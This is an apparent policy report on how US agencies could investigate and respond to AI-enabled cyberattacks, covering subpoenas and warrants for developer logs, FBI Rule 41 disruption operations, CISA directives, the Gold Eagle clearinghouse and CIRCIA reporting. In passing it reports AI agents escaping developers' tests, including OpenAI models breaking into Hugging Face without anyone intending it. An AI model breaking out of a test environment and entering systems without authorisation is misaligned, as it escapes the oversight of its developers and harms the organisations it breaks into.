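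If the attacker used a hosted model, agents would also send the developer a preservation letter, which does not require a judge's approval. The letter covers only records that exist when it arrives, and it obliges a communications or computing provider to keep them for 90 days, renewable once for another 90 days. Developers have offered some business customers "zero data retention" terms, under which the company does not store prompts or outputs. If those terms applied, there might be little to preserve.

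### What a model developer holds

When an AI agent carries out an attack through a developer's service, the developer's servers handle the operator's instructions, the model's replies, the commands it issues and their results, which sometimes include the stolen data. If the developer keeps records of these exchanges, they can provide a nearly complete account of the crime.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how investigators get such records from companies that carry or store other people's communications. It forbids those companies to volunteer customers' data to the government, with some exceptions, and requires stronger legal process for more revealing data. Applied to an AI developer, it would work roughly like this:

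| Records | What they could show | Usual legal process |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, sign-in times, internet addresses, card or bank account number | Who opened the account, and from where | Subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance |
| Other usage records, such as the number of requests and which models the customer used | The pace of the attack and links to other accounts | Court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
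| Prompts, outputs, uploaded files and the agent's commands | What the attacker wanted and what the model did | Search warrant, based on probable cause |
| Logs of the developer's own tests | How an agent escaped | Voluntary handover or a subpoena |

The act's text would allow investigators to obtain some older content without a warrant, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires one for email, and large providers have insisted on one since. In a counterintelligence case, the FBI can also demand basic subscriber details with a national security letter, which an FBI official signs without going to court.

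One of the two main ways to get contents without a warrant is for a provider to disclose them voluntarily in an emergency. The provider may do so if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury. An attack that is shutting down intensive care units would meet that test, but the theft of a company's designs would not. The FBI can ask for the disclosure but cannot compel it.

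A provider may also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. A developer could argue that a customer who hacks through its service is abusing that property. This is probably the most natural basis for reporting a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, but the argument is weaker if only other companies are harmed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separately protected companies that shared technical signs of an attack, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

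Tracing the attack would be legally simpler if it came from an AI agent that had escaped from its developer's own tests. No customer would have written the prompts, so OpenAI and Anthropic could give investigators their test logs as they would any other business record.

### Whether the 1986 act covers AI conversations

The act covers electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, as email does, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. A chatbot fits the first definition awkwardly because the user is not writing to another person. It fits the second better, but the act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider may not access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. The act might therefore not protect conversations that a developer uses to train its models.

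If the act does not apply, a developer could volunteer a hacker's whole transcript, subject to its contracts and other privacy laws, and prosecutors could try to subpoena it. It is also unclear whether the Fourth Amendment would still require a warrant. *Warshak* suggests that it would, because people confide in chatbots much as they do in email. But under an older rule, people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Privilege is a separate question from the need for a warrant, but prosecutors could use similar reasoning to argue that they don't need one.

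The constitutional argument mostly does not apply to a foreign hacker, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States. The statute could then be the only real limit. A cautious agent would still get a warrant, since a warrant is sufficient under every reading of the law. Homeland Security investigators served one on OpenAI in 2025 for a ChatGPT user's records in a child-exploitation case.

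### When there are no developer logs

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer receives no prompts or outputs, so a warrant served on the developer would produce nothing about the attack. The site that hosted the model's files might have a list of downloaders, but for a popular model that list could include hundreds of thousands of people.

Investigators would have to look for the computer that ran the model. Large models need expensive processors, which many attackers rent, so a cloud company may have payment records and a disk that investigators could obtain with a warrant. Google caught a Chinese-aligned group running a model inside its victims' cloud systems, and the group left its tools on machines that the owners could let the FBI examine. An attacker who uses a private server in a country that does not cooperate with investigators leaves them much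 less evidence.

Records held by a foreign developer can be just as hard to obtain. Under a 2018 law, a warrant can compel an American company to produce data it stores abroad. The law does not help with a company such as DeepSeek if the records and the people who control them are in China. The Justice Department could ask Beijing for legal assistance, but that would be slow at best and probably pointless if the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

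### From a machine to a name

Attribution means working back from the attacking machines to the people who used them, and then to whoever paid or directed those people. Investigators compare the attackers' internet addresses, malware, working hours and choice of targets with those in earlier cases. They also follow payments, and sometimes have an informant or an intercepted message.

AI weakens some of these clues. Analysts used to learn a good deal from a programmer's habits and spelling mistakes, but a model can write new code in a neutral style for each victim. A skilled attack also points less clearly to a state than it once did. But an operator's prompts can reveal the goal of an attack in plain language, which malware rarely does. Even if the operator hid their identity by opening the account with a false name and a stolen card, investigators would still have a transcript.

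Public attribution can lag far behind detection. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. It announced no arrests or charges and identified no culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI may know more than it has published.

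### Disruption and Rule 41

The FBI can act against an attacker's tools before it has identified or arrested anyone. It has carried out 50 "sequenced operations" since the start of 2025, including one that drove Russian military intelligence from American home routers, according to *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* (Matishak, 2026). The bureau's September 2026 strategy calls for more frequent disruption and faster warnings to victims.

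Some of these operations change software on victims' computers. The legal basis is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which covers search warrants. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could ordinarily authorise searches only within one federal district, so investigating a campaign with victims across the country might have required dozens of warrants. An amendment that took effect that month lets a single judge authorise remote searches and seizures nationwide if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. It also covers computers whose location has been hidden by technical means.

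In the Microsoft Exchange case in April 2021, a judge in Houston let the FBI, under this rule, enter hundreds of privately owned servers through back doors that hackers had left on them. Agents used the hackers' passwords, copied each back door as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They did not patch the underlying flaws or look for other malware. Most owners learned of the operation afterwards, because the rule requires only reasonable efforts to give notice and the judge had allowed a delay.

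The FBI worked on a much larger scale in August 2023 against Qakbot, a network of infected computers that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' systems. It had found more than 700,000 infected machines worldwide, including over 200,000 in the United States. Agents redirected the network's traffic to servers the FBI controlled, which instructed the infected machines to download an uninstaller. The government also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. But Microsoft saw new Qakbot emails by that December, and in May 2025 prosecutors charged a man in Moscow whom they described as the network's leader. They said he had kept attacking companies by other means.

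Judges issue these warrants without hearing from the owners, so courts have rarely had to decide how far a rule about searches and seizures covers deleting software. A faulty command could also break a machine whose owner never agreed to the operation. The FBI reduced that risk in both cases by testing its commands first, which was practical because every victim had much the same malware. The FBI would lose that advantage if an AI agent built a different back door for each victim.

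The administration also wants companies to help. The White House's August fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), describes a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with one executive director each from the Justice Department and Homeland Security. Companies would take part under government direction and control. The Justice Department was still working through the rules in September, according to *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

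### Intelligence support after the 2025 reorganisation

President Obama created the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center in February 2015, after the agencies struggled with an attack on Sony Pictures. Its staff combined classified reports with intelligence bought from security companies, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. An old ODNI job notice shows that they were also supposed to write event reports for each Cyber UCG.

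The centre also held a single contract that gave federal agencies access to commercial threat intelligence, and it arranged monthly classified briefings for infrastructure operators, according to *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the centre's core functions would move to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate and the National Intelligence Council, the office's senior analysts. An ODNI fact sheet called the centre redundant because the council already monitored cyber threats, and estimated the saving at $10 million a year. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical to sharing cyber information across the government. The redundancy argument is reasonable for analysis, which several agencies produce,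 but weaker for distribution, because the centre was the only office responsible for it.

Gabbard did not need Congress's permission because Congress had never written the cyber centre into law. Congress's next intelligence act, part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Congress, 2025), ordered the closure of ODNI's biosecurity centre and provided that any reference to that centre in law would now mean ODNI. The act made no such provision for the cyber centre, which PPD-41 still names.

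The National Intelligence Council's cyber team now seems to do most of this work. A 2026 ODNI job notice describes a deputy on the team who would track how well intelligence collection addresses the main cyber questions, identify gaps and build partnerships with industry, but it does not mention PPD-41 or Cyber UCGs. In a crisis, ODNI would still be the lead agency and would probably send this team, though no public document assigns the team that role.

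*Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported on November 23, 2026, that Jay Clayton, the current director of national intelligence, would also be acting national cyber director until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies. Clayton already had AI duties, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He would therefore lead both intelligence support and White House cyber coordination. That could speed up decisions, but it removes a separate official who might question the intelligence agencies' account of an attack.

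Most of the secret intelligence comes from other agencies, such as the NSA and the CIA. The CIA made its cyber espionage unit a full mission centre in October 2025, with more resources to analyse and disrupt threats, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division*.

### Using foreign intelligence in a criminal case

Intelligence officers and prosecutors may share information. Rules that kept them largely apart ended after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The NSA could tell the FBI that a foreign officer controls a certain server, and agents could use the tip to decide where to look. Restrictions are tighter when prosecutors want to use the intelligence in court.

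Prosecutors need the Attorney General's approval to use surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in a criminal case, and they must notify a defendant whose communications they plan to use. The defendant can ask a judge to exclude the material, though the judge may review it in secret. Section 702 of the act lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The version Congress passed in April 2024 bars the FBI, with narrow exceptions, from searching the collected data for Americans' information solely to find evidence of a crime. Prosecutors may use Section 702 material against an American for certain offences, including computer hacking.

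Agencies often prefer to keep a source out of court. Investigators can use the source's tip to obtain the same fact through a subpoena or warrant, so that the trial evidence comes from a provider's records. Defence lawyers object that this can hide how a case began. If the trial requires classified material, a judge can approve an unclassified summary. If no fair substitute exists, the government may have to drop a charge. Instead of prosecuting, officials can publicly blame a foreign government for the attack or impose sanctions, neither of which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

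Information also flows from criminal cases to the intelligence agencies. Grand jury proceedings are secret, but prosecutors may share foreign intelligence from them with intelligence and defence officials. NSA could therefore obtain some of the records a developer gave the FBI under subpoena, even though NSA has no power to demand them. A pending bill would explicitly state that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would not stop such sharing.

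### Section 4 of Executive Order 14409

Section 4 of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names the federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and mentions people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose.

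The section creates no new offences, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The task is ongoing and has no due date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In practice, the section would work through staffing and prosecutors' choice of cases. It gives the FBI no new access to a developer's records and provides no way to bring a hacker in Beijing or Moscow to trial.

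It also assumes that a person used the AI to commit a crime. The main computer fraud offences require someone to have entered a system intentionally and without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no employee appears to have intended it, so even if the FBI established exactly what happened, a prosecutor would struggle to charge anyone under the laws named in Section 4.

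## What CISA can and cannot do for critical infrastructure

CISA's work does not depend on finding someone to prosecute. Its staff could help a hospital remove an intruder, whether a foreign spy, a criminal or an AI agent that had escaped from a test, but the hospital would have to agree. CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies and demand limited information from internet providers. It mainly offers services and advice to the private companies that own most critical infrastructure.

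### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's strongest power comes from section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, part of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. CISA writes the directives and checks compliance. Some deal with routine administration, such as *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which gave agencies 30 days to register a security contact for each of their .gov domains so that people outside the agency who found a flaw would know whom to tell.

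The secretary of homeland security can respond to a known or reasonably suspected threat with an emergency directive, which can order any lawful step that protects an agency's systems. CISA issued one in 2020 over SolarWinds. Since January 2021, CISA has also had the power to hunt for intruders on civilian agencies' networks without asking the agencies first. It has no such power over national security systems or the networks of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. CISA cannot fine an agency that ignores a directive, so it relies on pressure from the Office of Management and Budget, which influences agencies' budgets.

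Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance. The White House wanted faster defence of civilian federal systems, more programmes that supply AI-enabled defensive tools, and easier access to security tools for state and local governments and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools could include covered frontier models, which are AI models that the NSA's director judges to have passed a classified threshold for hacking ability.

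The main result was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's client alert. That was eight days after the order, so CISA had probably begun drafting the directive earlier. The directive replaced two older ones, Executive Gov reported. One had given agencies 15 days to fix any critical flaw in a system connected to the internet. Agencies must now concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and may leave some low-risk ones until a system's next major upgrade. This approach makes sense if AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

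Agencies must also check whether a hacker got in before they patched a flaw, because patching does not usually remove an intruder, as HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explained. The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA urged them to follow it. It does not apply directly to federal contractors either, but agencies must review their contracts with those that run or support their systems.

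CISA appears to have published much less about getting AI tools to hospitals and utilities. A directive cannot pay for a rural hospital's security tool or require a developer to supply one, so progress there depends on money, staff and companies willing to provide the tools.

### A subpoena for finding owners

CISA sometimes finds a vulnerable device on the internet, such as a pump controller, but cannot tell who owns it. The internet provider knows which customer uses the device's IP address. Section 659(p) of title 6 lets CISA's director subpoena the provider for the customer's identity so that CISA can warn the owner.

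Congress gave CISA a narrow subpoena power. The U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* limits each subpoena to 20 devices or systems of types that critical infrastructure commonly uses, which excludes home computers and household routers. CISA can ask for a customer's name, address, length and type of service, and subscriber number or network address, but not for connection times or payment details, which the FBI can get with an ordinary subpoena. CISA must coordinate each subpoena with the Justice Department and notify the owner within seven days of receiving the information. If a provider refuses to comply, CISA has to ask the Attorney General to go to court.

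If an AI agent were attacking one type of pump controller and CISA found 300 of them with no known owner, CISA would need at least 15 subpoenas to identify the owners and would then have to contact each one. These subpoenas do not cover an AI developer's prompts, outputs or logs, so CISA could not use them to learn what the agent had done. CIRCIA provides a separate subpoena for companies that fail to report an attack.

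### Help that companies can refuse

Section 659 also requires CISA to keep teams that hunt for intruders, respond to incidents and help restore service "upon request". CISA offers free scans of an organisation's internet-facing systems, and it can monitor industrial equipment continuously if the operator agrees. It can publish an alert without anyone's consent, so alerts are one of its fastest ways to help thousands of organisations at once.

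CISA may refuse a request for help. The U.S. Code leaves assistance to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", and helping one company does not entitle another to the same help. In an AI-enabled campaign against hundreds of small utilities, CISA would have to choose which to help, and a utility it turned away would have little legal recourse. CISA could help more of them by adding private specialists to its teams, but only with the victim's approval.

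A company may be more willing to show its weaknesses to CISA because the agency cannot fine it for them. But because CISA's help is voluntary, a company may not call at all, and Colonial Pipeline did not when it was attacked in 2021.

### Sector agencies and AI developers

CISA shares this work with the sector risk management agencies for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Section 665d of title 6 makes these agencies their sectors' everyday federal contacts. They assess risks, pass on threat information and support the response to incidents, in coordination with CISA. CISA itself fills this role for eight sectors, including communications, chemicals and information technology.

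The role carries no power to give companies orders. Where the government can require security measures, its power comes from other laws and varies widely:

| Infrastructure | Sector risk management agency | Main federal security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Department of Energy | Mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which federal energy regulators approve |
| Banks | Department of the Treasury | Rules and examinations by bank regulators |
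| Hospitals | Department of Health and Human Services | Rules protecting patients' electronic records |
| Drinking water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Risk assessments and emergency plans for systems serving more than 3,300 people |
| Software and computing services | CISA | No general requirements |

AI is not a separate critical infrastructure sector. A model developer fits best in the information technology sector, which covers companies that make software or supply computing services. That would make CISA its sector agency. No statute names OpenAI or Anthropic as members of the sector, and membership alone would not oblige them to do anything. CIRCIA's final rule determines whether they would have to report attacks.

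CISA already had some ties to these companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide for people considering government work, described an initiative within CISA's industry partnership that worked with leading AI developers on cyber defence.

### Gold Eagle

Developers and infrastructure operators can now also work with a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 2(d) of the June order directed the Treasury, not CISA, to form it in consultation with CISA, NSA and the National Cyber Director. The order made participation voluntary for companies. The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026.

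The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before Mythos. But large banks were among the model's first users, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had reportedly pushed for faster action on risks to banks and other critical infrastructure, according to Horizon. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle and that the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA support it.

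The White House (2026) credited open-source software groups and critical infrastructure companies with building the system but did not name them. As of July 22, the government still had not identified the participating companies, according to Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) in *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described Anthropic as a likely participant and noted that officials had not said which agency would run daily operations.

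CISA gave more detail on August 14, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reported. Together with what officials said at the launch, it suggests that a flaw moves through the system roughly like this:

1. A company, researcher or agency reports a flaw, often one that an AI model has found.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicate reports.
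3. A report that meets CISA's standards opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs.
4. Analysts contact the software's maker, while government and industry engineers decide which flaws matter most and help to fix them.
5. The maker releases a patch, and the clearinghouse passes the information to agencies and infrastructure operators.

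Accounts differ on where vulnerability reports go first. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), VINCE receives them, but according to CISA, Gold Eagle screens them first. Either way, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says that CISA tries to coordinate with the finder and the product's maker so that all three publish at the same time. Early publication would tell attackers about a flaw before users could fix it.

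Gold Eagle cannot make a software company write a patch or a utility install one. Companies should report an attack in progress through the existing incident-reporting channels, not through Gold Eagle, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another law firm alert.

Several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the programme was too small or run by the wrong agency. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that Congress had given the job to CISA and that the government should restaff CISA instead of recreating its work elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said the Treasury lacked the trust that researchers and software makers had built with CISA and Carnegie Mellon. She also warned that Carnegie Mellon's team had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Most people who find flaws will probably still report them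 directly to the software's maker, and a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

The experts were more hopeful about the end of the process. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, thought the government could do a lot of good by telling people about a flaw and how to respond. Federal agencies often know which industries hackers are targeting, while a volunteer who maintains free software usually doesn't. Moussouris also saw value in the government removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected, if it did this well.

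She urged officials to set a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. As of December 5, 2026, the government does not appear to have published a baseline or a count of flaws fixed through the programme. Officials said at the July launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in and validating flaws, but that doesn't show whether it has helped.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

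Gold Eagle depends on companies volunteering information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of the legal risks of doing so. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing defensive measures or technical signs of an attack, which can include software flaws. It also keeps the information confidential, limits regulators' use of it and lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

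When a company shares information with the government, its protection from lawsuits generally depends on using Homeland Security's channel. That is a good reason to keep CISA involved in a Treasury clearinghouse. Some companies may still hesitate to share. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

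The law also lapsed in 2025, was temporarily revived, and was later extended only to September 30, 2026. At the July launch, a senior White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". On September 3, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described widespread support for a long-term renewal that Congress had not yet passed. A company considering sharing in December would need to check whether the protections had continued past September 30.

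If the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information lapsed, companies could still share it and look for protection in contracts or other government policies. But negotiating terms takes time, and during a fast attack, a company's lawyers might hold back a warning that its engineers were ready to send.

### Staff, models and meetings

CISA has taken on this work with far fewer people than it had at the start of 2025. By June, more than a third of its staff had left, including over a dozen senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). In a November memo, the acting director put the vacancy rate at about 40 per cent across key mission areas, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

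The president's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut CISA further. It would eliminate 867 positions, leaving 2,865, and shrink the field force that advises local operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Estimates of the funding cut range from $386 million to more than $700 million, probably because they start from different baselines. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security said it was removing duplicate or nonessential programmes and making the agency more efficient. John Bambenek, a security consultant, replied that the White House seemed to want CISA to protect only federal computers and leave states and companies "to fend for themselves".

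In June 2026 CISA began a push to hire 329 people, according to MeriTalk. Later that month Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the agency "about half-staffed" and promised to fill about 600 jobs. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that by September 9 about 250 recruits had passed screening but were still waiting for security clearances. They would fill roughly two-fifths of the jobs Mullin promised, and new staff need time to learn the work. Hiring priorities included cybersecurity and regional field staff, the people a small utility would be most likely to meet.

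It is unclear from public accounts whether CISA's incident response teams can use the most capable AI models. Officials said at the launch of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse that it would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, but they were speaking only about the clearinghouse. A response team without such a model might have to work through an intruder's traces by hand while the attack continued at machine speed.

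CISA also lost its main setting for confidential talks with industry in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The council let officials and companies discuss threats without the public meetings that federal advisory committees normally hold. In September 2026, CISA was setting up a new coordination structure called ANCHOR, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). If ANCHOR is not working when an attack begins, officials may have to assemble the right companies by telephone.

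### The 2026 attacks on water systems

Water utilities are hard for CISA to protect because it can only offer them help, and many of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States are too small to employ a security specialist. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of these systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it.

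In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Within days, CISA and other agencies warned operators of the same type of controller to change its factory password and disconnect it from the internet. The advice was simple and applied to thousands of sites, but each utility had to see it and act on it.

In the summer of 2026, hackers again attacked water utilities, targeting operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves (Starks 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). Starks does not link the attacks to AI, and no agency appears to have said that AI carried them out. It is unclear how many utilities asked CISA for help or how quickly they got it, so the attacks do not show whether CISA's response worked.

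In October a coalition of security companies and infrastructure operators urged CISA to use its stronger powers and issue a directive on federal agencies' operational technology. The General Services Administration alone owns or leases about 8,000 properties, many with computer-controlled power, heating and ventilation. Government auditors had found in September that most civilian agencies had not implemented 2023 security requirements for such equipment.

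A directive could not have bound the utilities, and the coalition did not claim that one would have prevented the water attacks. Michael Garcia, the coalition's policy director and until recently a CISA employee, argued that a directive would show private operators what to ask of their suppliers. He also thought the government should take "its own medicine". The coalition cited AI as a reason for urgency, saying it makes poorly separated industrial networks easier to explore and attack.

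### CISA's absence from the White House task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI's security risks. According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. The task force did not include CISA, which works with infrastructure operators as part of its job.

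Critics see the omission as continuing a loss of civilian expertise that began with the staff cuts. CISA knows many of the people who run power plants and water systems, and a new body would have to build its own relationships with them or rely on CISA's. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had already reported that former officials and industry leaders feared CISA could no longer prepare operators for a wave of AI-enabled attacks.

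The administration describes the task force as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping the United States competitive. In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's wider policy as a coordinated government-wide effort. Officials do not appear to have explained publicly why they left CISA out. They may have wanted a small group close to the president, or doubted that an agency with an acting director and hundreds of vacancies could take on more work.

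The task force does not change CISA's legal duties. Section 659 still makes the agency a civilian contact point for sharing threat information between the government and companies, and PPD-41 still gives Homeland Security the lead on asset response. But a utility manager with a failing control system could now reasonably wonder whether to call CISA, the EPA, the FBI or the White House.

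## What CIRCIA would make companies report, and where AI developers fall

CIRCIA would settle part of that question for larger utilities by requiring them to report a serious attack to CISA within three days. Congress passed the law in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. No company has to report anything under it yet, because the duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. As of December 5, 2026, CISA does not appear to have published that rule.

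### What Congress fixed in 2022

The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) requires a "covered entity" to report a "covered cyber incident" within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. CISA cannot set an earlier deadline. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack would otherwise be too minor to report. Covered entities that report must also preserve relevant data and send updates until they tell CISA that the incident is over.

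A report must describe the affected systems, the flaws the attacker exploited, the attacker's methods and the kinds of information taken, as far as the victim knows them. It must also include any information that identifies the people responsible. The statute's list of required details does not include whether AI carried out the attack, though a victim could mention this when describing the methods.

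If CISA suspects that a covered entity has failed to make a required report, its director can ask the entity for information. If the entity does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. The director cannot delegate the decision to issue a subpoena. These enforcement powers do not apply to state and local governments, so a city-owned water system would have to report an attack, but CISA could not subpoena it for failing to report.

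CISA must share each report within 24 hours with the relevant sector risk management agencies and with other federal agencies that the president or a designee chooses. The statute does not name the FBI, ODNI or NSA as recipients, so their access depends on that choice. Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours.

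CISA must check each report for signs of a continuing threat and quickly send out anonymised warnings. It must also review any "significant" incident, under a test that closely follows PPD-41's, and publish ways to prevent similar incidents. This duty is in a statute, so it survived the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

Congress tried to make reporting safe for companies. Agencies can use a report to counter cyber threats, prevent serious harm or prosecute the attacker, but regulators cannot punish a company using information obtained solely from its report. The public cannot get the report through freedom of information requests, and nobody can use it as evidence in a lawsuit. These protections are weaker for a company that waits for a subpoena, because CISA may give the company's answers to prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against it.

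### Who would have to report, and what counts

Congress left CISA to decide which organisations are covered entities and which incidents are serious enough to report. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), published on April 4, proposed answers to both questions. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would send about 210,000 reports by the end of 2033. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, with slightly more than half falling on industry. Companies would spend the most on working out what the rule required of them.

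Under the proposed text, which CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) reproduces, an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector could qualify in either of two ways. It could be too large to count as a small business under federal standards, which vary by industry and usually depend on revenue or staff numbers. Or it could meet one of 16 sets of criteria that apply whatever its size. These cover, for example:

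- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and the small rural hospitals that the government classes as "critical access";
- water systems that serve more than 3,300 people;
- electric utilities that already have to report certain incidents to the Department of Energy or under the grid's security standards;
- companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government.

The incident must also be "substantial", which means that it leads to at least one of four results:

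1. A substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's systems.
2. A serious effect on the safety and resilience of its operations.
3. A disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services.
4. Unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company.

CISA gave examples of the first result. A large data theft or an intruder's lasting access to a system would typically count. Even brief access could count if the intruder reached the credentials that control a network. A public website going down for a few minutes normally would not count. The first three results count regardless of cause, including whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

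CIRCIA excludes events that threaten security without actually harming it, so a failed break-in would go unreported. In an AI-run campaign against hundreds of utilities, failed attempts at the first few might be the earliest warning the others could get.

### The delays

CISA had until October 2025, 18 months after publishing the proposal, to issue a final rule. In August 2025 the administration moved the target to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then scheduled public town halls for March 9 to April 2, 2026, to hear from industry again. A gap in Homeland Security's funding forced it to cancel them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

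CISA held the meetings in June. In early July the government set September as the new target for the final rule, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA missed that target. On October 1 it sent the final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them.

The public has not seen the text that CISA sent. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October note from the law firm Wiley, said that it was unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal and that the office had often cleared final rules within a few weeks. CISA's rule was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The review can take up to 90 days, or until December 30.

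A major rule ordinarily cannot take effect until at least 60 days after publication, which gives Congress time to reject it. Even a rule published on December 5 would therefore normally impose no reporting duties before February 2027, and CISA could give companies longer to prepare.

### Industry's objections and CISA's replies

MeriTalk reported that many of those who submitted written comments on the proposed rule asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the work it requires and fit it better with other federal requirements. CISA described the town halls as a limited extra chance to refine the rule's "scope and burden", according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. All three are lawyers at Covington & Burling, which advises companies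 on such rules.

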